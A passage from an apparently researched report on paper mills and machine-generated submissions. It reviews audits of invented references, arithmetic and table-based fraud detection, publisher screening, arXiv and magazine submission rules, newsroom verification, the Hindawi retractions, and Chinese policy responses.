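| Collection | Excess share of references | Estimated invented references that month |
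|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The annual figure includes a projection for the last third of the year, made by assuming that the trends continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team checked a random tenth of recent papers.

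A stricter audit by Maxim Topaz's group at Columbia University found far fewer fabricated references. The group checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and identified 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two audits, and their totals are hard to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in one month is twice what Topaz's group found over about three years.

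The two teams counted different things. Zhao and colleagues counted any unexplained rise in missing titles, even one with another cause, such as more citations of obscure sources. Topaz's group counted individual references and used AI to separate fabrications from formatting discrepancies such as shortened titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Strict checking can discard most candidates. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, 30 of 464 suspicious references remained after people checked them by hand. The true number probably lies between the two estimates.

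The evidence that fabricated references are increasing is stronger than the evidence for how many there are in total. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of papers in which Topaz's group found a fabricated reference rose about sixfold, from one in 2,828 to one in 458. In early 2026 it reached one in 277. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 20 affected papers at language-technology conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025.

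An invented reference is weak evidence of a mill. Zhao and colleagues found that many papers contained a few invented references, while the number with mostly invented references had barely risen. Invented references were most common in papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications. This pattern fits people who asked a chatbot for references and didn't check them, some of whom will have done real research. A mill that reuses a genuine paper's reference list would pass a check for invented references.

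Reviewers rarely notice invented references. The team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with invented references into journals, and 85.3% of those references were still there after publication. Published references can then mislead later searches, because Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. The audit accepted a title if several papers cited it, so it would count an invented reference as real if enough authors had copied it.

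### Averages that cannot occur

Simple arithmetic can expose some invented results. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives the example of 28 people who answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, with a reported average of 5.19. Every answer is a whole number, so the total must be one too. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. Those totals give averages of 5.18 and 5.21, so no set of 28 answers can have an average of 5.19.

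With 28 people, an average can have only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings, so a randomly invented average would fail about 72% of the time. With 100 people or more, practically every average to two decimal places is possible and the test detects nothing. It is therefore no use for detecting formulaic NHANES papers, which draw on thousands of people and usually on real data.

Brown and Heathers could test 71 articles from leading psychology journals, and 36 contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 of them and received nine sets. Each set confirmed at least one reporting error, and two articles needed extensive corrections. Mills can hardly have produced half of these articles, so most of the errors were presumably mistakes such as typos or wrong group sizes.

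The test can also flag averages that are correct. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic reported impossible averages, and the researchers replied that each score combined two or three answers per person. In the example above, three answers from each of 28 people would make 84 answers, so an average of 5.19 would be possible (436 ÷ 84). The same problem can arise when researchers record ages in fractions of a year or when answers are missing.

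Rounding can also determine whether a reported average passes. In a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, 40 people per group answered eight yes-or-no questions, and one reported average was 5.67. A group total of 227 gives exactly 5.675, which normally rounds to 5.68. The 2026 commentary calls this a borderline failure, but Brown and Heathers would have passed it because they let such cases round either way. The journal later retracted the trial over concerns about its data and statistics.

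### Generated tables

A chatbot can lay out a results table with the right method names and column headings, but it has to make up the numbers. To detect such tables, *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) uses a language model to compare how surprising the labels and the digits are. In invented tables, the labels tend to look ordinary while the digits look odd. Invented numbers also repeat more often and progress more smoothly than numbers from real experiments.

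Researchers collected 1,012 recent papers on language technology and had GPT-4o write 976 fake ones on similar topics. Their best detector caught 93% of the fakes in a test set while wrongly flagging about 5% of the genuine papers. At the same false-positive rate, it caught only 22% of fakes from the newer GPT-5.2. Text detectors show the same kind of drop when models change. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables did only moderately better than guessing.

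The experiment also leaves out honest papers in which a chatbot formats results from a real experiment. Every machine-written paper in the test had invented numbers, so the detector may partly be recognising how chatbots lay out tables. Huang and colleagues recommend using the detector only to choose which papers a person should read closely.

Someone checking a suspect paper will usually want the raw data. In *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools in the fight* (Lumbard and Routledge, 2025), two editors of *PLOS Medicine* call a vague promise of data "on request" a warning sign, especially in a paper with odd statistics, though they accept that patient privacy can be a good reason not to publish data. Not sharing data is a weak sign by itself, because more than half of the psychologists Brown and Heathers asked for data didn't supply it.

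### Sources, bylines and payees

Newsrooms have no database of interviews, so an editor has to contact the people quoted. These checks exposed the articles under Victoria Goldiee's name. A single denial can be wrong, since people forget short conversations or regret what they said, and a press officer may have supplied the quotation without telling them. Several denials about one article are much harder to explain, particularly if the writer can't produce a recording or an email.

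A byline with no track record is a weaker sign of fraud. Beginners have no record, and open calls exist partly to find them. Writers who have changed their names may also appear to have none. Nor does this sign catch someone like the impostor who posed as Caroline Williams, because her record was real.

An editor can also compare the byline with the name on the payment details. A mismatch may be innocent, because some writers are paid through an agent or a company, and fiction writers often use pen names. Two supposedly unrelated bylines with the same bank account would be more suspicious. But payment problems tend to appear late, as they did at *Wired*, which had already published Margaux Blanchard's article.

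## Checks before publication

An editor who spots a mill's manuscript before publication can reject it, but after publication the journal has to investigate and withdraw it. Venues in science, fiction and journalism have therefore been adding checks at submission. Some make it more expensive to submit work, some make it harder to impersonate someone else, and some help editors notice fraud. All of them also affect honest people, especially newcomers editors don't know.

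### Shared screening by publishers

The STM Integrity Hub is a screening service that publishers run jointly through their trade body, the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers (STM). Joris van Rossum of STM told Chemistry World that the aim was to keep fraudulent papers out of peer review, which would also save volunteer reviewers' time. When a manuscript reaches a member journal, software checks it for signs of a paper mill and sends any warnings to the publisher's staff, who can also submit suspicious manuscripts manually. Elsevier and Springer Nature contributed programs they had built for their own use. Each publisher decides what to do about a warning.

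Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) reported in January that the Hub was catching about 1,000 suspected mill submissions a month. The table combines that count with figures from The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024), STM (2025) and STM (2026).

| Date | Manuscripts screened a month | Publishers | Suspected mill submissions stopped a month |
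|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | more than 20,000 | not given | not given |
| September 2025 | 125,000 | more than 35 | about 1,000 |
| June 2026 | 200,000 | more than 50 | about 1,000 |

The number of submissions screened grew by 60% between the last two rows while the number stopped stayed the same, so the share stopped fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. The newer members may attract fewer mill papers, or mills may have learned to avoid the warnings. But the data in the June document are still dated September 2025, so perhaps nobody updated the figure of 1,000 stopped submissions.

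Lumbard and Routledge cite an estimate that mills produced 1.5% to 2% of the papers published in 2022. If mills had sent the same share of the 125,000 monthly manuscripts, they would have sent between 1,900 and 2,500 a month, and the Hub would have caught roughly half of them. It probably caught a smaller proportion, because the estimate covers papers that had passed review, and mill papers should make up a larger share of submissions than of published papers.

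The figures come from the publishers and count suspected cases. They don't show how many of the 1,000 authors were honest, or how many rejected manuscripts later appeared elsewhere. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), based on interviews with 18 specialists at 13 organisations, acknowledges that publishers still need to work on false positives, because too many would overwhelm the staff who check them. Some large publishers now employ more than 100 people on research integrity. An author whom the software wrongly flags may never learn why, since publishers such as Frontiers keep their criteria secret from mills.

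The Hub also covers only part of the market. Members pay based on how many manuscripts they receive, and the trade body vets applicants from outside its membership. Thousands of publishers don't take part, and a journal that sells acceptance, as some on ARDA's list may have done, has no reason to join.

### The same manuscript at several journals

Journals forbid authors from submitting a manuscript to more than one journal at a time, but editors normally see only the submissions to their own journal. A mill can therefore submit to several journals in parallel and keep the first acceptance. The Hub compares submissions across publishers, and Knowledgespeak reported that it was the first service able to do so. IEEE and Taylor & Francis were among the early users.

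This check mainly slows mills down. If each journal takes three months to decide, a manuscript that needs five attempts takes fifteen months when submitted to one journal at a time, but only three when submitted to all five at once. That delay would matter to customers with promotion deadlines. Kim Eggleton of IOP Publishing told STM that the Hub's tools do in moments what once took hours of manual review, but STM has not published how many duplicates the check finds. The check may also have trouble detecting copies that a chatbot has reworded, as standard plagiarism software did in Maupin and colleagues' small test.

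Similarity checks can also lead journals to reject the wrong author, as happened when Vijayalakshmi submitted her own version of her stolen study. A cross-publisher check at the time of the theft might have helped her, but only if both journals had taken part and someone had asked whose version came first.

### Who the authors and reviewers are

More than 7,000 journals now collect ORCIDs, free identification numbers that distinguish researchers with the same name. Some publishers also ask for an institutional email address and a link to a staff profile. Many require the corresponding author to confirm that every listed author contributed to the work, but this safeguard is about as weak as the declaration that *Clarkesworld*'s submitters lied on.

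Identity checks work against invented people and impostors. The former professor who stole a guest editor's identity might not have passed one. But a mill's customers are usually real researchers who need the paper for their jobs. A doctor who buys third authorship can supply a genuine ORCID, a hospital address and a staff profile.

An honest doctor may be unable to supply a hospital email address, since many clinicians use private accounts, as do retired and unemployed researchers. For papers on health datasets, Byrne and Stender recommend a milder rule that requires only one author to have an institutional address. This would accept a beginner who has a colleague at a university, but it would also accept five strangers who bought authorship alongside one real professor.

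Limits on author-suggested reviewers are easier to defend. An editor who ignores the suggestions, or looks up each reviewer's address independently, blocks the fake reviewer addresses that Springer blamed for the *Tumor Biology* retractions. The editor must spend extra hours finding reviewers. Newcomers lose little, and may gain, because established authors have more friends to suggest.

Choosing reviewers independently doesn't stop a review mill, whose reviewers may be real scientists with good credentials. To detect review mills, IOP Publishing built software that looks for the same report attached to different manuscripts, as described in Information Today Europe's *New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews*. Some publishers also inspect the reviews after an editor has decided to accept a paper but before anyone tells the authors. This is a good time to check because the file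 then contains the reviews, the revisions and any late additions to the author list.

### Demands for raw data

Since 2014, *PLOS Medicine* has required authors to publish the data needed to reproduce their findings, unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle. Lumbard and Routledge regard this as a defence against fraud as well as a service to readers. Someone who invents the results of a laboratory experiment would also have to invent hundreds of consistent measurements, which other people could then test.

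They offer no figures for how much fraud the rule has prevented. PLOS also applied the rule to its other journals, but it did not stop the group of *PLOS ONE* editors who passed papers to one another between 2020 and 2023. A data requirement works only if somebody opens the files, and an editor doing a friend a favour won't open them.

Requiring authors to share their data does nothing to stop formulaic papers, whose data are already public. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices*, call this a circular problem, because open datasets are also the raw material for quickly generated papers. This is a good objection to treating openness as a general solution, but a weaker one to releasing the data from one small laboratory study, which gives a mill far fewer combinations to try than a national survey with 700 variables.

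Honest authors who use patient records have the most work to do, because they must remove identifying details or arrange controlled access. A large university has staff for this, but a provincial hospital may not.

### Restrictions on open-dataset papers

Frontiers has the clearest evidence that a submission rule can change what authors send. In July 2024 it began refusing Mendelian randomisation studies unless they included independent validation. These studies use inherited gene variants to estimate whether something, such as high cholesterol, causes a disease, and public genetic data make them quick to produce. Submissions of such studies fell by 61% in the first month and by more than 70% overall, according to the publisher's *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025). By September 2025, Frontiers had rejected 5,513 of these studies.

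In 2025 Frontiers extended the rule to all papers based on simple queries of public data. These papers must now include new experiments or data from the authors' own institution. Frontiers rejected 1,382 NHANES papers between May and mid-September, or at least 300 a month. Its journals had received 286 NHANES submissions in November 2024, so people were still submitting them in large numbers after the publisher tightened its checks.

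The fall in genetic studies is striking because near-certain rejection did little to deter people from sending chatbot stories to *Clarkesworld*. Scientific authors, and especially mills, submit repeatedly and read the rules, unlike a beginner who has watched a video about easy money.

But authors who stop sending papers to Frontiers can send them elsewhere. Spick and colleagues counted 5.5 times as many papers using FinnGen, a Finnish genetic database, in 2025 as in 2022, and the share with "causal" in the title rose from 17% to 31%. These annual totals show that one large publisher's rule was not enough to bring the numbers back to the old trend, though they can't show where any manuscript went after a rejection.

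Other publishers have chosen lighter rules. PLOS now applies common standards for the research question and the age of the dataset, and asks researchers to complete a checklist of what an observational study should report. Rumi Chunara, a researcher at New York University who sometimes uses public data, thinks the restrictions are reasonable. In NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*, she says that this kind of checklist takes a lot of time but "makes for good-quality work".

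An honest author can complete a checklist in an afternoon or two, but a requirement for outside validation may stop them from publishing. Public datasets let people do research without patients, laboratories or grants, and the Frontiers rule requires the resources they lack. Byrne and Stender warn that extra friction shouldn't penalise good science, and that mills adapt to requirements nobody enforces.

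Spick and colleagues would put part of the barrier at the database instead, by approving users and making them register their analysis in advance. Registration addresses the 95 unreported tests, since a reader could see what the researcher had planned. But when anyone can already download the data, nobody can prove that the plan came before the first look. More radically, they also suggest that journals treat any simple association in a public dataset as already available online and therefore not worth publishing. A graduate student who found a real and surprising association would then need to do more with it, which seems reasonable.

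### New rules at arXiv

arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computing, before peer review. Volunteer moderators check submissions but do not review them as a journal would. It received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Not all of this growth is fraud or even bad work, since AI tools speed up honest research too.

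arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year. In autumn 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because, 404 Media reported, many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". In January 2026 it ended the practice of letting first-time submitters in on the strength of a university email address. They now need an endorsement from an established author in their field, and Library Learning Space reproduced a news item in which Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, linked the change to a rising number of fraudulent submissions.

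The third rule is a one-year ban for anyone who submits unchecked chatbot output. After the ban, the author must get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. This high threshold should protect nearly all honest authors, but it also limits the ban to people who didn't read their own paper. The Next Web notes that the rule won't catch fluent text with invented data.

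Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast a person could write papers, and calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. A submitter may also have only three papers in process at once, and rejected papers count towards the total.

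Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported. That was 4% more than in September. Submissions had first passed 30,000 a month in March, so they had been growing by up to 5% a month before the cap, and one month's figures give little sign that the cap slowed growth. One reason may be that the cap applies to the person who uploads the paper. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to upload. Another may be that much of the growth comes from people who each send one or two papers, whom the cap doesn't affect.

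The cap does not affect a typical newcomer. The cell biologist Avasthi (2026) objects on behalf of fast workers, arguing that arXiv now lets its moderators' spare time determine how much science enters the record. She is right that moderators' time now sets the limit, but without the cap everyone would presumably wait longer. The endorsement rule is harder on beginners. Somebody with a good supervisor gets an endorsement by asking, while a self-taught researcher or a student at a small college has to persuade a stranger, and strangers who receive many such requests have good reason to ignore them.

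### Fiction magazines

*Clarkesworld* stopped the generated stories at once when it closed submissions in February 2023. But it also turned away nearly 40 legitimate stories a day, so it could not stay closed for long.

Bans are easy to impose, but a banned person can return with just a new email address. Bans probably work best on beginners who would have given up anyway. A wrongly banned writer loses a well-paying market, so it matters that Clarke bans only when he is sure.

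Sorting software does less damage, provided an editor still looks at what it flags. If the program only moves a suspicious story down the queue, a false positive makes the writer wait longer. The evidence that Clarke's own program works is that *Clarkesworld* has stayed open through the later bursts of submissions. The program doesn't settle what to do about stories he suspects are partly generated but can't be sure about.

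Limited submission periods did not protect *Uncanny* from the flood, and they are harder on some honest people than on others. A nurse who writes at weekends may not finish a story before submissions close.

The case for reading fees is stronger. Suppose a magazine that pays $700 for a 5,000-word story charges $3 to consider one. If time is valued at $15 an hour, the fee raises the cost of submitting a story generated in ten minutes from $2.50 to $5.50, so the submitter must sell one story in 127 to break even, instead of one in 280. For a story that took 40 hours to write, the fee raises the cost from $600 to $603, an increase of 0.5%.

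*Clarkesworld* buys about one story in 176, so with a $3 submission fee, writers as a group would pay roughly $530 in cash for every story that earned one of them $700. The fee would be a greater burden for a beginner in Lagos or Manila than for an American professional, and the beginner might have no easy way to pay it. Clarke said in February 2023 that fees would sacrifice too many legitimate authors. He also ruled out printed submissions, and considered identity-checking services too expensive and too patchy, since gaps in their coverage would shut out whole countries.

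A submission fee that deters hobbyists would not deter a paper mill, which may collect $3,500 for one manuscript. A journal would have to charge hundreds of dollars per submission to deter mills, and honest authors in poor countries would stop submitting long before the mills did.

Self-publishing platforms have no editors to protect, so they limit quantity. In September 2023, Amazon capped new titles on its self-publishing service at three a day per account. That still allows more than 1,000 books a year, compared with 24 papers a year at arXiv, so the cap doesn't affect honest novelists and restricts only the largest operations.

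### Newsrooms

A written policy is the easiest defence for an editor to adopt. *Undark* has freelancers tick a box about its AI rules, but it reports that this hasn't stopped machine-written pitches. A writer who is willing to invent an interview will also tick the box dishonestly. A policy still helps an editor cancel a commission, because the writer can't claim not to have known the rules.

Phone and video calls have worked much better. Wales, Goldiee and one of The Tyee's correspondents all gave themselves away on a call or avoided one, and a call would probably have exposed the false Caroline Williams, who dealt with *Science* only by email. These are only the cases that came to light, so they don't show how often a practised liar gets through a call. Software that imitates voices and faces will presumably make calls less reliable.

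Ten-minute phone calls to all 300 people who answered Dinneen's open call at City AM would have taken 50 hours, compared with less than two for the ten whose ideas he liked best. A great advantage of pitches is that the editor can put off the slow check until only a few candidates are left. Fiction editors can't do this, because judging the story takes the most time.

The most direct check is to write to the people an article quotes, which for Goldiee's *Dwell* article would have meant ten short emails. This does not harm an honest reporter, except where a source spoke in confidence and would not want a second message. It does not catch invented first-person essays or real interviews done under a false name.

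Asking for payment details before publication, instead of after it, would cost a newsroom nothing and might have kept *Wired* from publishing an impostor's work. But honest people can fail this check, since many freelancers outside North America and Europe depend on PayPal or similar services. It also wouldn't catch every impostor, since *Science* paid one.

### Known writers and unknown ones

The table sets the main defences side by side.

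| Defence | What it raises | Honest people who pay most |
|---|---|---|
| Reading fees, postal entry | Cost of each submission | Writers who are poor or live abroad |
| Caps on numbers | Cost of sending in bulk | Very productive authors |
| Outside validation for public datasets | Cost of making a paper | Researchers without their own data |
| Bans | Cost of identity, slightly | Anyone banned by mistake |
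| ORCIDs, institutional addresses, payee checks | Cost of a false identity | Independents, some doctors, freelancers abroad |
| Endorsement, known writers only | Cost of a false identity | Everyone without contacts |
| Shared screening, duplicate checks | Chance of being caught | Authors flagged in error |
| Calls, emails to quoted sources | Chance of being caught | Almost nobody, though editors lose time |

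Language models have made the defences in the first rows more attractive because they cut the cost of producing a submission, and a fee restores some of it. But fees and caps apply to honest and fraudulent work alike. Checks that raise the chance of catching fraud distinguish between the two, at least roughly. They mainly require staff time, which a publisher with a hundred integrity specialists can provide more easily than a magazine with one editor.

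Identity checks suit newsrooms better than journals. Most of the invented-journalist cases depended on a false name or biography, while people who buy authorship of a paper can use their real names and biographies.

The strictest identity check is to accept work only from people the editor already knows. In 2023, Clarke considered limiting *Clarkesworld* to writers who had submitted before. He could easily have done so, but called it unacceptable because it would have shut out new authors, whom he considers essential to the field's future. Ending open calls would create the same problem for newsrooms, since editors issue them partly to find reporters from outside their own circle. A newsroom without open calls would have avoided Blanchard, Goldiee and Wales, but it would also have lost an unknown number of good first articles.

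Turning away unknown writers saves editors an amount of time that is fairly easy to count and often smaller than it seems. The extra submissions to *Asimov's* in February 2023 would have taken Sheila Williams about 32 hours to read, which is a serious burden for one person but hardly a reason to stop reading work by strangers. A false article does more harm, but an editor can prevent most of it by calling the writer and emailing the sources before publication.

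Relying on known writers also gives impostors a reason to use their names, as the Caroline Williams case showed. An editor who commissions only from familiar names would still need to confirm that an email came from the person it named, using a phone number or address from earlier work.

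## Retraction, delisting and changes to incentives

Checks at submission do nothing about mill papers that are already published, so journals have to retract them. The largest clean-up so far took place at Hindawi, an open-access publisher that the American publisher Wiley bought in January 2021 for almost $300 million. Before the sale, Hindawi generally retracted papers that people reported as fraudulent, according to Parashorea tomentella (2023) in *Hindawi Garbage Sorting System, Based on Citations*.

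### Hindawi's special issues

Some Hindawi journals then grew at a rate that is hard to explain by a sudden rise in good research. Most of the growth came from special issues run by guest editors. The Cambridge engineer Nick Wise counted the papers in several journals in *What is going on in Hindawi special issues?* (2022), and the table shows three of those journals.

| Journal | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2022, up to 12 October |
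|---|---|---|
| *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing* | 368 | 2,429 |
| *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience* | 163 | 3,079 |
| *Computational and Mathematical Methods in Medicine* | 225 | 1,488 |

Wise examined one special issue on harvesting energy for wireless devices. Of its 62 papers, two had "wireless" in the title and none had "energy". One was about the consumer market for table tennis. A single guest editor handled 60 of the papers. In 51 papers, the corresponding author used an email address from Ma'anshan University, where none of these authors worked. Many of the addresses were nearly sequential, and Wise concluded that somebody had bought a block of them. On one day in July, the issue received 19 papers, 18 of them with addresses from that university.

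Wise pointed out the pattern on Twitter on 6 September, when the issue had 40 papers. It gained another 22 in the next five weeks. He published his full account on 12 October, and a reader noticed that the journal had accepted the latest paper that day.

Other outsiders had found problems much earlier. The blogger jamesclaims, in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, reports that Hindawi papers received more than 2,000 comments on PubPeer before August 2022. One from February 2021 reported duplicated images, and later ones reported tortured phrases and incoherent mathematics. The total doesn't show how many comments concerned mills, because any large publisher attracts some criticism and the blogger describes only five of the comments. Neither Wiley nor Hindawi monitored the site, and their staff investigated a comment only if somebody brought it to them.

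Hindawi's account starts in April 2022, fifteen months after its sale to Wiley, when a chief editor raised concerns about papers in one special issue. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) reports that the company's investigators found the same text in different reviews, a few people who reviewed a great many papers, and some reviewers who replied extremely quickly. The investigators then looked for the same people in other journals. In September, Hindawi announced 511 retractions in 16 journals.

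In April 2023 Hindawi announced 1,200 more retractions, according to Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023). By December it had retracted over 8,000 papers that year, more than all publishers together had retracted in any earlier year. The total later passed 11,300.

Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, delisted more than 50 journals from various publishers. Nineteen belonged to Hindawi, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Addressing paper mills and a way forward for journal security* (2023). Wiley dropped the Hindawi name, and in 2024 it closed 19 former Hindawi journals. Chemistry World's *Nineteen journals shut down by Wiley following delisting and paper mill problems* quotes the company's explanation that the closures were normal business practice. The 19 journals Wiley closed are not necessarily the 19 that Clarivate delisted.

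### What it cost Wiley

Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023) reported that Wiley's interim chief executive estimated the lost revenue at $35–40 million for the financial year. ISSN's *Wiley shuts 19 scholarly journals amid AI paper mill problems* (2024) gives a revenue decline of $18 million. The two figures may cover different periods, and neither includes the staff time spent on the investigation.

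A third figure, a $3.7 million legal settlement, is more doubtful. jamesclaims, in *The Hindawi Files. Part 3*, found it in Wiley's annual report for 2023 and concluded that shareholders had sued over Hindawi. The filing mentions only a dispute "related to consideration for a previous acquisition". In company sales, "consideration" means the price paid, so the dispute may have been with the sellers of another business.

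The special issues earned the publisher money in author fees for a while. Some mills used Hindawi's fee waivers to keep more of their customers' money, as a post on Dorothy Bishop's blog points out (deevybee, 2023). Hindawi's terms also ruled out refunds, according to a reader who quoted them in a comment on Retraction Watch's 2022 report.

The clean-up also missed papers. About two years after the first announcement, jamesclaims searched the archive for "bosom", a common tortured form of "breast", and quickly found an unretracted cancer paper that listed two kinds of calcification, "microcalcification and microcalcification".

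### Why retraction takes years

An editor who receives a complaint normally writes to the authors, asks for their data and gives them time to answer. If the answer is poor or never comes, the editor may ask the authors' university to investigate, which takes longer. A retraction can damage a career, and authors may threaten to sue, so publishers word the notices carefully. Hindawi's investigation team included lawyers from both companies.

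This procedure works fairly well for one doubtful paper by a real research group, but badly for hundreds of papers from a mill. Someone who bought a paper has no data to send, and almost none of the suspected authors answered Sabel's question about data. If the mill supplied the email addresses, as Wise suspected at the wireless journal, the letter goes to the mill instead of the named author.

Richardson writes that when people report a group of related papers, the publisher usually replies that it will consider each article on its own merits. Judging the papers separately discards what is often the best evidence, the resemblance between them.

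Taylor & Francis's journal *Bioengineered* began investigating a surge of submissions and requests to change authors in 2021. Clarivate put the journal on hold in 2024 and delisted it in May 2025. The publisher then stopped new submissions and marked more than 1,000 articles as under investigation, following an analysis led by the biomedical scientist René Aquarius. In October 2026 the journal retracted 119 papers, and its investigation is still unfinished (Retraction Watch, *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*, 2026).

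Readers keep using the papers in the meantime. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one co-author who named the Pharmakon network. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite them. This sample is much broader than the 120 publications that McIntosh and colleagues examined, and some of the papers may be sound research with one dubious co-author.

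### Retraction in batches

Most retractions now appear on the same day as at least nine others from the same journal, according to Richardson. Misra (2023), in *A look behind the scenes of bulk retractions from Sage*, recalls that retractions were rare when she began graduate work almost 15 years earlier. Retraction Watch's *A new journal record* reports that Sage, where she works on research integrity, has since retracted more than 1,500 papers from a single journal. In 2026 *Ceramics International* withdrew 56 papers over concerns including overlapping images, doubts about data and suspicious changes of author. An outside expert requested more than 50 of these withdrawals, according to Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns* (2026).

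Mills sell papers in batches, and one corrupt guest editor can accept a whole issue, so papers with the same fault tend to be discovered together. Publishers can also save work by handling them together. Hindawi chose the first 511 papers it retracted based on reviewer activity alone, so it didn't have to prove that any particular result was false.

The drawback is that some of those papers may report real research. An honest author who sent a paper to a corrupt special issue had no control over the reviewers, and several readers of the Retraction Watch report objected that peer review was the publisher's job. They have a point about blame and fees. But a paper that nobody honestly reviewed shouldn't still be presented as peer-reviewed. A notice that gives manipulated review as the reason, without accusing the authors, is fair to both sides, provided that employers read the reason as well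 as the word "retracted".

### One mill paper in four

Richardson and colleagues combined dozens of specialists' lists of suspected mill papers and compared them with the Retraction Watch database. In data up to 2020, journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers. Suspected papers are increasing faster than retractions, and if current trends continue, the researchers estimate that journals will eventually retract only about 25%.

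The true share is probably lower than this estimate, because the specialists who compiled the lists could include only papers that somebody had noticed, and a mill paper that nobody has noticed is very unlikely to be retracted. The share could be as low as 2.6% if the retractions that Cheng and colleagues counted are compared with an estimated 400,000 suspected mill papers, though the two counts use different criteria.

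The 2020 cut-off has the opposite effect, because it leaves out most of the special issues that Hindawi later cleaned up. Publishers could also change their habits. Hindawi and PLOS have retracted about nine in ten of their papers with tortured phrases, while AIP Publishing has retracted one in a hundred. With differences that large, one in four reflects publishers' average effort and needn't be a limit.

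Closer scrutiny alone probably doesn't explain why some fields have more retractions than others. Richardson and colleagues tested this on several closely related fields of RNA biology. Journals corrected papers at similar rates in all of them, which suggests that readers re-examined the fields about equally. But the retraction rate was around 4% in the fields that mills had targeted and about 0.1% in the others. The correction rate is, however, a weak measure of how suspiciously people were reading.

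### Delisting

George Washington University tells its researchers that when Clarivate delists a journal, it stops indexing the journal's papers, counting the citations they make and calculating the journal's impact factor, which is the average number of recent citations per paper. All three matter to people who buy papers from mills, so delisting can ruin a mill's product without anyone investigating individual papers.

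Delisting a journal also penalises every honest author in it, which may be one reason indexes do it sparingly. Richardson reports that each index delists fewer than 100 journals a year. Web of Science's 2025 journal rankings covered more than 22,000 journals, 600 more than the year before. Richardson and his colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of mill papers will ever be in a delisted journal. This projection uses the same lists as the retraction estimate and has the same weaknesses.

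Delisting visibly affects sellers, since ARDA replaced its delisted journals with new ones, but nobody has shown that delisting reduces the number of papers sold. The effect on publishers may be more useful. Wiley's losses gave other companies a reason to look for mills, which complaints on PubPeer had not done. According to jamesclaims, Springer Nature listed mass retractions and exclusion from Clarivate's journal rankings as business risks when it went public.

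### China's quotas and bonuses

Retraction and delisting happen after somebody has bought a paper, while reforms of hiring and promotion are meant to remove the reason for buying one. These reforms matter most in China because it has the largest share of the world's retractions, according to Times Higher Education's *China ‘spends $7 million’ on research for retracted papers* (2026).

In February 2020 China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying cash bonuses for individual papers and to rely less on counts of papers in Web of Science journals. People kept buying papers after that. All but three of the 62 papers in Wise's 2022 special issue had Chinese authors, and the number of cancer papers flagged as possible mill work peaked that year. Some of these papers may have been in preparation before the reform, and there might have been more without it.

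Some employers also seem to have kept paying rewards for papers. In July 2026 China's health commission published its fifth list of penalties in paper-mill cases, reproduced in 新华网's *第五批涉“论文工厂”学术造假行为调查处理结果公布* (2026). One hospital researcher in Zhangzhou had to return a reward for a paper published in September 2021, nineteen months after the ministries' instructions. The notice doesn't give the amount or show whether the hospital paid it, so the case is only weak evidence that the rule was slow to reach hospitals.

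The government is now testing other ways of judging researchers at 123 universities and institutes. *科技部：牵头开展学术不端撤稿论文专项整治工作* (周, 2026) reports this from a September press conference, at which ministers gave no figures for any change in paper buying. The pilots could provide some. Comparing the share of suspect papers at the 123 institutions with the share at similar ones outside the scheme, before and after it started, would give better evidence than any available about the 2020 reform. Retraction counts would be a poor measure, because they rise when the authorities investigate more.

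### Punishing buyers and sellers

China also names the buyers it punishes. 科学网's *严重学术造假！国家卫健委通报一批调查处理结果* (2026) reproduces the health commission's sixth list, from November 2026, which has 12 cases. In one, an author at a Dalian hospital had bought a paper, published in 2017, about a gene-regulating molecule in breast cancer. He lost his award and had to return the bonus, and he can't lead publicly funded research for ten years or seek promotion for six. His co-authors received formal warnings and shorter bans.

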